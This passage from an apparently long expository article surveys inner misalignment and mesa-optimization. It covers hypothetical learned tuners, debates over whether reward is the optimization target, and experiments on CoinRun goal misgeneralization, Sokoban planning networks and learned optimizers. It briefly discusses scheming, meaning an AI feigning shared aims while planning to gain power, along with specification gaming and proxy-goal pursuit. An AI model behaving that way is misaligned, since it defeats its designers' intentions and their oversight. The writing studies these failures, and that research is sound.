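| Steep weight starts with 9 times the squared error | 0.50, 0.34 | 0.90, 0.48 | 0.90, 0.47 |
| Flat weight starts with 100 times the squared error | 0.50, 0.34 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.50, 0.33 |
| Only the flat weight counts | 0.50, 0.34 | 50, 33 | 0.50, 0.33 |

The second row identifies the replayer, which does not react to a larger error. It merely performs worse in the new conditions, so there is no reason to credit it with a goal. The third row distinguishes the damper from the loss-follower. The damper keeps damping the steep weight although most of the loss now comes from the flat one, and after 10 steps its loss is 48, compared with 42 for the loss-follower. It does badly even on the objective as written, while competently doing something else. This is the pattern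 we would expect from inner misalignment, provided that brief retraining shows the damper could have used the flat weight's error.

The last row shows what happens when the target is swapped without changing the gradients. The loss-follower jumps to a rate of 50, which lowers the loss it now receives but would throw the steep weight far off. Its target came from outside, and its fault is that it looks only one step ahead, which was good enough for a 10-step score.

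Behaviour alone cannot show whether the network searches for a good rate or calculates it directly. In this problem the damper's best rate is $A/(A+1)$, where $A$ is the steep weight's squared error. One network might use only that formula, while another might predict the error for a thousand candidate rates and take the rate with the lowest. The two would choose almost identical rates in every test, but only the second is a mesa-optimizer under the 2019 definition, because it compares candidates.

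### The case for inner misalignment

Some researchers would see a learner like the damper as an early, harmless example of a general problem. Langosco and colleagues conclude from their experiments that a model trained on an objective may pursue a proxy for it instead. They trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles on the way.

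Another of their experiments more closely resembles short-horizon bias. An agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the bottleneck. In testing the ratio was reversed, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Similarly, fast early progress in training a network is most of what matters in a short run but much less of what matters in a long one.

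Hubinger and colleagues explain that an outer loop might not detect a learner's own goal, because it selects learners by their outputs and has no access to the objectives behind them. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the score depends on the lamp. A learner whose objective is to light the lamp and a learner whose objective is to press the button will behave identically. A proxy objective can even be the better choice for the outer loop, because a learner that pursues something useful for its own sake does not have to work out why it is useful. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a child who avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts, without calculating the effect on having descendants twenty years later.

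On this view, correcting the score is not enough, but these arguments concern trained systems in general. The closest published case to a short-horizon tuner is Shah and colleagues' grid-world agent, which kept gathering shields past step 25, when its training episodes had ended. The problem can be easy to fix once someone knows about it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it.

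### The case for blaming the written objective

Krakovna and colleagues' account of specification gaming and Wu and colleagues' account of short-horizon bias both support this reading. The outer loop selected for a low loss after a few steps, and the tuners it selected achieved one. If the three imaginary tuners were rescored at 300 steps, the outer loop would reject all of them in favour of something like the patient schedule. This fix doesn't require finding out which tuner had a goal, so a builder may gain nothing from investigating their goals.

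A bolder version holds that capable learners will come to aim at the score itself. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes this argument in a comment on an essay by Alex Turner. He says that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever should bring reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will usually favour reward-seeking over time. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has also argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. If they are right, the reward that designers specify matters even more.

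*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), the essay they dispute, defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, and argues that training won't usually produce one. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens the robot's habits of spotting and binning rubbish. The reward doesn't strengthen any computations about the button, because the robot had none, so the robot has no particular reason to seize the button later.

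Turner also argues that we cannot infer an agent's goals from what it was selected for. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a target that is also the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it.

The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that Turner should claim only that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. Byrnes gave the example of an agent that comes to like completing the task early on and is then clever enough to avoid experiences that would change that preference. A co-author of the 2019 paper said its framework already implied Turner's main point. Turner answered that the paper still calls reward functions "objectives", when they are better understood as schedules of reinforcement. Turner later limited the essay's claims to model-free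 policy gradient algorithms.

Turner's argument is a reason not to assume that the tuner pursues a low 10-step loss. The written objective can still be at fault, because it determined which habits the outer loop strengthened. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric from a target state. Here the meta-objective is the metric that shaped the tuner, while a target state would be something the finished tuner steers towards. Turner also questions whether the problem should be divided into outer and inner alignment at all. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two* (2023) summarizes the objection that writing a nearly perfect loss function and then getting an AI to care only about it adds unnecessary difficulties or assumptions at every step.

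### The case for breakdown without a goal

A network can also fail in new conditions because it has learned rules that work only in conditions like those in training. On this account, the damper learned a formula for noisy steep weights, VeLO learned rules suited to 20,000 steps, and describing either as having a goal adds nothing. Belrose and Pope defend the general position, which they call goal reductionism. They argue that an AI learns a collection of heuristics that different contexts activate, and that a goal is a summary of the resulting behaviour, which people may or may not find convenient.

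One result from CoinRun fits this view. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's actor, which chose moves, and its critic, which predicted reward, had learned different proxies, so the network as a whole had no single goal.

Belrose and Pope also dispute one of the main reasons for expecting hidden goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes a counting argument as reasoning that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, an X is more likely. Hubinger and colleagues reason this way when they say that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will have the wrong objective, because many wrong objectives fit the training data as well as the right one. Belrose and Pope themselves argue against the claim that AIs will scheme, meaning that they will pretend to share their designers' aims while planning to gain power.

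They reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. One network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets nearly all the others wrong, yet the network did well on new problems. Training can also find the bad solutions. When researchers deliberately rewarded failure on held-out data, they got networks with nearly perfect training accuracy that did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training, which in principle starts from the same place, found a network with 98.5% test accuracy, so it does not pick at random from all the solutions that fit the training data.

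In a comment on their essay, Byrnes answers that Belrose and Pope should count programs instead of functions. Simple solutions are then numerous, because a short program leaves many spare bits that can take any value. This count predicts that networks will generalize, and it can still predict that a powerful AI will have the wrong goal. But Byrnes's argument applies only to an AI that understands its situation well enough to give the right answers in training for the sake of some other aim. Byrnes says this is far beyond the CoinRun agents, and agrees that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom where such scheming is out of the question. A tuner with a few thousand weights surely can't scheme this way either, so the number of goals it could have had is little evidence of whether it has one.

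## What experiments on trained inner learners have found

Researchers have investigated whether trained networks have goals of their own by examining and editing the networks' weights and activations, and by testing the networks in new conditions. A misaligned mesa-optimizer would have an internal search process, an objective that guides the search, and a mismatch between that objective and the one its designers scored. Most experiments so far have shown only one or two of these features.

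### Inside four learned optimizers

In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2021), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues trained a small recurrent network as the optimizer for each of four problems: linear regression, the Rosenbrock function (a curved valley in two dimensions), a classifier with 8,577 weights for two crescents of points, and an MNIST digit classifier with 82,250 weights. The score was the average training loss over the run, and each optimizer beat tuned versions of momentum, RMSProp and Adam on it.

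The optimizer handles every weight $w$ separately and receives only its gradient $g$. It keeps an internal state $h$, a list of numbers that it updates at each step:

$$h' = F(h, g), \qquad w' = w + r \cdot h'$$

Training sets both the function $F$ and the readout $r$. To see what an optimizer does, the researchers froze the state $h$, varied the gradient $g$ and plotted the resulting change in the weight. The slope of this curve is the effective learning rate. They also looked for fixed points, where the state stays constant as long as the gradient does. Near a fixed point, even a complicated network behaves almost linearly.

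This analysis revealed four familiar techniques:

- **Momentum.** Near a fixed point, the state splits into independent parts that each follow $v' = \lambda v + \alpha g$ plus a constant, which is the formula for momentum. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, a gradient still has 35% of its influence ten steps later. On the Rosenbrock function one part did nearly all the work, while on MNIST several shared it.
- **Gradient clipping.** The curve flattened at large gradients, which limits the size of any one step. The Rosenbrock optimizer made use of the flat region, but the linear-regression optimizer rarely reached it.
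- **Learning-rate schedules.** When the researchers fed in zero gradients, the state still drifted from its starting point to a fixed point, and the effective learning rate changed along the way. This happened in the linear-regression and MNIST optimizers.
- **Learning-rate adaptation.** Holding the gradient at a large value drew the state towards points where the curve was shallower, which lowered the learning rate. RMSProp has a similar effect but achieves it differently.

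The MNIST optimizer also used lower learning rates for bias terms than for other weights, and higher rates in later layers. Maheswaranathan and colleagues note that this is only a correlation, since the optimizer might be responding to something else that varies with depth.

None of this behavior resembles the pursuit of a separate target. The zero-gradient test is the most informative, because an optimizer steering the weights towards such a target might have moved them even with zero gradient. Instead, the state drifted only in directions that do not affect the readout, which changed how strongly the optimizer would respond to later gradients but did not move the weights. The built-in schedule is closer to the replayer in the earlier example, which went through a fixed list of rates.

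The study found no internal search and no mismatched target, though it was not designed to look for either. These optimizers could hardly have steered towards a target of their own, since they never received the loss or the values of the weights. VeLO receives much more information, so the result may not extend to it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also say they do not fully understand how the mechanisms fit together.

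The score as written did have a visible effect. On linear regression, the learned optimizer achieved a lower average loss than momentum by making faster progress early in the run, although momentum kept lowering the loss late in the run.

### Agents trained across many tasks

A recurrent agent trained on many tasks can learn a new one without changing its weights, by storing its observations in memory. In theory, an agent that maximizes its average score over the training tasks will act like a Bayesian whose prior matches how often each kind of task occurs. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using problems where they could calculate the ideal behaviour.

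Ten of their tasks involved predicting random draws, such as flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had freshly drawn coins or machines. If every bias is equally likely, the ideal probability of heads after $k$ heads in $n$ flips is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

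For each task, researchers trained ten networks and compared them with the ideal agent over 500 episodes. The networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the ideal agent's, and in the bandit tasks they earned nearly the same reward. In examples from one prediction task and one bandit task, the agreement continued to step 30, beyond the length of the training episodes.

The researchers then compared the internal states. An ideal coin predictor needs to remember only the number of heads and tails. They trained a separate network to translate the agent's memory into these counts, and the translated states gave nearly the right outputs. Translating in the other direction worked less well, because the ideal predictor has the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the trained agent may also store the order, and one ideal state can't be translated into two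 different agent states. The agreement in outputs is better evidence than the state comparison, because even untrained networks sometimes matched well on states. A large random network tends to give every history its own state, which makes translation easy.

The designers gave these agents a target, which was accurate prediction in ten tasks and reward in four. The experiment did not show that the agents search internally, since an agent can turn counts into an action without comparing plans. It also found no mismatch between the target and the score.

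The training tasks supplied the prior, which can cause trouble when conditions change. Suppose nearly all the training coins are close to fair, so the agent starts as if it had already seen 49 heads and 49 tails. After ten heads in a row, the ideal agent for those tasks gives heads a probability of 55%, while an agent trained on evenly spread biases gives it 92%. If the coin is heavily weighted toward heads, the first agent does worse, but its objective is still accurate prediction.

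Changing the meta-training procedure can also change what an agent learns to optimize. Ordinary Bayes-optimal agents maximize only average reward. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) altered the procedure and produced agents that were sensitive to risk and to gaps in their information.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Mikulik and colleagues compared a network's behaviour with a known solution. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, identified an optimization algorithm inside the network itself. They trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest case, a fixed matrix turns each state $s_t$ into the next one. The network has to work out the matrix from the sequence so far, and a natural way is to choose the matrix $\Phi$ that minimizes the squared error on the steps already seen:

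$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{i+1} - \Phi s_i \rVert^2$$

One step of gradient descent on this error, starting from $\Phi = 0$ with learning rate $\eta$, gives $\Phi = \eta \sum s_{i+1} s_i^{\top}$. The prediction for the next state is then

$$\Phi s_t = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} (s_i \cdot s_t)\, s_{i+1}$$

This adds up the past outcomes, each weighted by how closely the state before it matches the present state. An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, also computes weighted sums of earlier items, and a simplified version called linear attention can compute exactly this sum.

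Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention and got the same solution, with weights that implemented one step of gradient descent almost exactly. The layer had also learned a starting value for $\Phi$ and a learning rate, which made it a version of MAML that runs in the network's activations. In a deeper linear network, replacing the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 numbers barely reduced accuracy.

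The evidence for standard transformers is less direct. The first layer combined each item with the previous one, forming the input-output pairs that least squares needs. Later layers came steadily closer to the correct next item. Prediction errors for networks with three and seven layers closely followed those of a hand-built algorithm run for three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned that algorithm for accuracy, not to imitate the transformer, which makes the match more convincing. All the data were synthetic, so the result does not show that large language models work the same way.

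The designers scored the network on next-item prediction and did not program it to minimize $L_t$. Minimizing $L_t$ is a good way to predict sequences of this kind, so the inner objective came from both the score and the data. Von Oswald and colleagues call the result a mesa-optimizer. It fits only the first of Skalse's two senses of "optimizer", because it solves a problem but doesn't steer anything outside itself. It also improves a single candidate solution through a fixed number of layers instead of comparing many candidates.

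The researchers found a small mismatch when they gave the trained networks a different task, in which regression examples appeared as a list of alternating inputs and answers ($x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on). The first layer still paired every item with the next, so it correctly matched $x_1$ with $y_1$ but also treated $x_2$ as the answer to $y_1$. With $n$ examples, this adds $n-1$ false pairs to the inner objective. Ordinary least squares given the same faulty pairs produced a similar error curve, so the error came from the objective the network was minimizing. Adding trained prompts to the input reduced the error. This system therefore optimizes an inner objective that doesn't fully match the task, but that objective is only a prediction error.

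### Agents that kept their skills but missed the goal

The best-known evidence for unintended goals comes from agents that move around simulated worlds. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents, including the CoinRun agent that ran past the moved coin, with ordinary reinforcement learning and no meta-learning. The agents were feedforward networks with no memory between steps.

A follow-up experiment tested what the agent was heading for. The coin had always been next to a wall in training, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall or just to go right. With the wall made passable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic's estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. In 950 test images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to that estimate.

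The agent may not have ignored the coin completely, since it missed the coin less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible. "Go right" is therefore a good but imperfect summary of its behaviour.

In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the learning process.

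Langosco and colleagues also tested their definition of goal misgeneralization on four kinds of path through a grid. The definition gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 7% for a memorized route that failed when the starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

In these experiments, the networks' behaviour fits a target other than the intended one, but this does not show that the networks perform search internally. A network that had only learned to press "right" and jump over obstacles would behave in the same way. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

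Shah and colleagues trained the agent that kept gathering shields with ordinary reinforcement learning. Gopher, which output the question "What's 6?", had ordinary language-model training. Of these cases, the agent that followed a misleading partner is the closest to meta-learning.

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) describe that agent's training in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*. Every episode had a new landscape and a new correct order for the spheres, so the agent had to learn the order within the episode and remember it, which amounts to memory-based meta-learning. An expert partner came and went during training, and an extra loss trained the agent to predict where the partner was.

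They measured reliance on the partner by

$$\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E} + \frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

Here $E$ is the expert's score. The agent's score is $A_{\text{full}}$ with the expert present throughout, $A_{\text{half}}$ with the expert present for the first half, and $A_{\text{solo}}$ with no expert. An agent that can only follow the expert gets about 0.75 on this metric, because it earns nothing once the expert leaves. An agent that also remembers the route gets about 1, and one that does equally well alone gets 0.

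In a simple world with four spheres, the agent went through all three stages during training, learning first to follow, then to remember, and finally to find the order by trial and error. The agent that Shah and colleagues tested came from the same project but had trained on a broader range of worlds. With the misleading partner, it scored far worse than an agent acting at random.

This result shows a mismatch in a learner that adapts within an episode, and the agent's steady following is consistent with pursuing a target. It is less clear whether the result meets Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires that the agent could still do the intended task. The procedure that broadened the range of worlds was designed to keep the agent learning from its partner, so the agent may never have reached the stage of learning by trial and error. If it didn't, it failed partly because it lacked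 that skill.

The training design also encouraged the agent to follow its partners, because every partner was an expert and the extra loss taught the agent to keep track of them. Bhoopchand and colleagues found individual neurons that encode social information and goal states, but this does not show that the agent compares possible routes. The developers suggested training with a wider range of partners so that the agent learns whom to follow.

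In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent trained with a correct reward eventually unlearned a bad habit. The agent earned reward for chopping trees, which regrew faster when more were standing. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the environment so that trees could not regrow once all were gone, the agent cut them all down and could not recover. This experiment also used ordinary training, and it gave no evidence of internal search.

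Many of these examples were designed to produce the failure, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore say little about how often it happens.

### Networks that plan

The clearest evidence of internal planning comes from agents trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agents were recurrent networks trained by model-free reinforcement learning, with no built-in planning algorithm or model of how moves change the board. Each network had three layers and ran through them three times before every move.

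In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read future moves from the network's activity. One probe predicted the direction in which a box would leave each square, with over 90% accuracy for pushes up to 50 steps ahead.

They then edited the activity to change the planned direction. On difficult puzzles, the next push changed as intended 49% of the time, and 83% of the time they could produce at least one alternative push that didn't immediately ruin the puzzle. When they forced a poor plan and then stopped editing, the network usually made a better one and followed it. This is good evidence that the agent had a target, because it continued towards the solution after losing its original route.

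The agent also solved more puzzles when the researchers gave it extra computing time. It sometimes gained this time by walking in circles before an irreversible push, and its plans changed 60% faster while it circled.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, made similar edits in puzzles with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route, so they altered its activity to make it plan the long one. The table shows how often it then solved the puzzle by the long route, and how often it did so after edits of similar size in random directions. They tested 200 puzzles of each type.

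| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Random edits | Box's route | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network built its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, extending several plans at once and dropping routes that turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues conclude that it had learned something close to a two-way search.

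The 2024 study had reached a more cautious conclusion. It defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. It found no signal for the value of a plan and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in this sense.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found much of the missing mechanism in the weights. They identified parts of the network, which they call path channels, that each represent a direction of movement. Activity in a channel at a given square means that a box or the agent should leave that square in that direction. The weights extend a path one square at a time and erase dead ends by sending negative signals back from obstacles. When two plans conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

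Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 58%, while erasing the 37 other channels cut it by 11%. Part of the gap is because there are more path channels, but erasing only 37 of them still cut the share by 41%. The researchers also made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, which enabled an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 puzzle.

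The researchers conclude that this network is a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment, and that its learned values differ harmlessly from the reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a route of nine pushes earns 0.4 less than a route of five. The activity in the path channels does not reflect this difference. The network usually chooses shorter routes because it extends paths only a few squares at a time, so a short path joins up first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

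There is strong evidence that the network performs search and has a target, even if its procedure looks different from a textbook search. The evidence for a mismatch between its objective and the reward is weaker, because in normal play the agent still tends to choose short routes, as the reward was designed to encourage. Most of the mismatch also disappears if the objective includes how paths grow as well as the activity in the channels. The detailed analysis covers a single trained network, though the main features also appeared in four others.

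### Predicting and changing a learned goal

Newer experiments test which goal an agent will learn and whether designers can influence it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze. They trained 12 agents on a single object and gave the other 96 a second stage of training, usually with a different object. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

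Training had never asked the agents to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Instead, a single score for each object predicted most of them:

$$P(\text{A before B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

When two objects' scores differ by 1, the agent reaches the higher-scoring one first 73% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the other pairs.

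After the second stage, agents were still attracted to features they had learned to seek in the first, even when the new object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, agents became more attracted to it and learned less about the new feature. The order of training therefore mattered. Brown and Young also built a small model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and it worked on kinds of training they had not used to fit it.

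Their agents generally followed shape more than colour, while Langosco and colleagues' maze agent followed colour. A prediction about which feature an agent will pursue may therefore hold only for similar networks and tasks. This study used ordinary reinforcement learning and observed only behaviour. It gives good evidence that the agents had stable targets, but no evidence that they used search. For many pairs of objects, the agent's preference could not conflict with the reward, because the reward never specified which object to prefer.

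*CoinRun* (2023) changed an agent's goal after training. A standard agent learned from 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. The researchers trained a different agent on the same kind of levels, then let it continue learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without telling it when it earned a reward. It learned to seek the coin. The coin and the end are in different places in the new levels, so an agent can notice, without seeing a reward, that reaching the coin and reaching the end are two different possible goals.

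Another approach is to train the agent to minimize regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earned. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward. If the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so training does little to correct it. But the agent's regret in that level is as large as it can be.

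*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimize their worst-case expected regret instead of maximizing their average reward. It proves that an agent close to the lowest worst-case regret cannot pursue the wrong goal, a guarantee that near-maximal average reward does not provide. In grid-world experiments, agents trained on random levels learned wrong goals. Existing methods that choose training levels by regret made this less likely, but they did not always find the policy that the proof requires.
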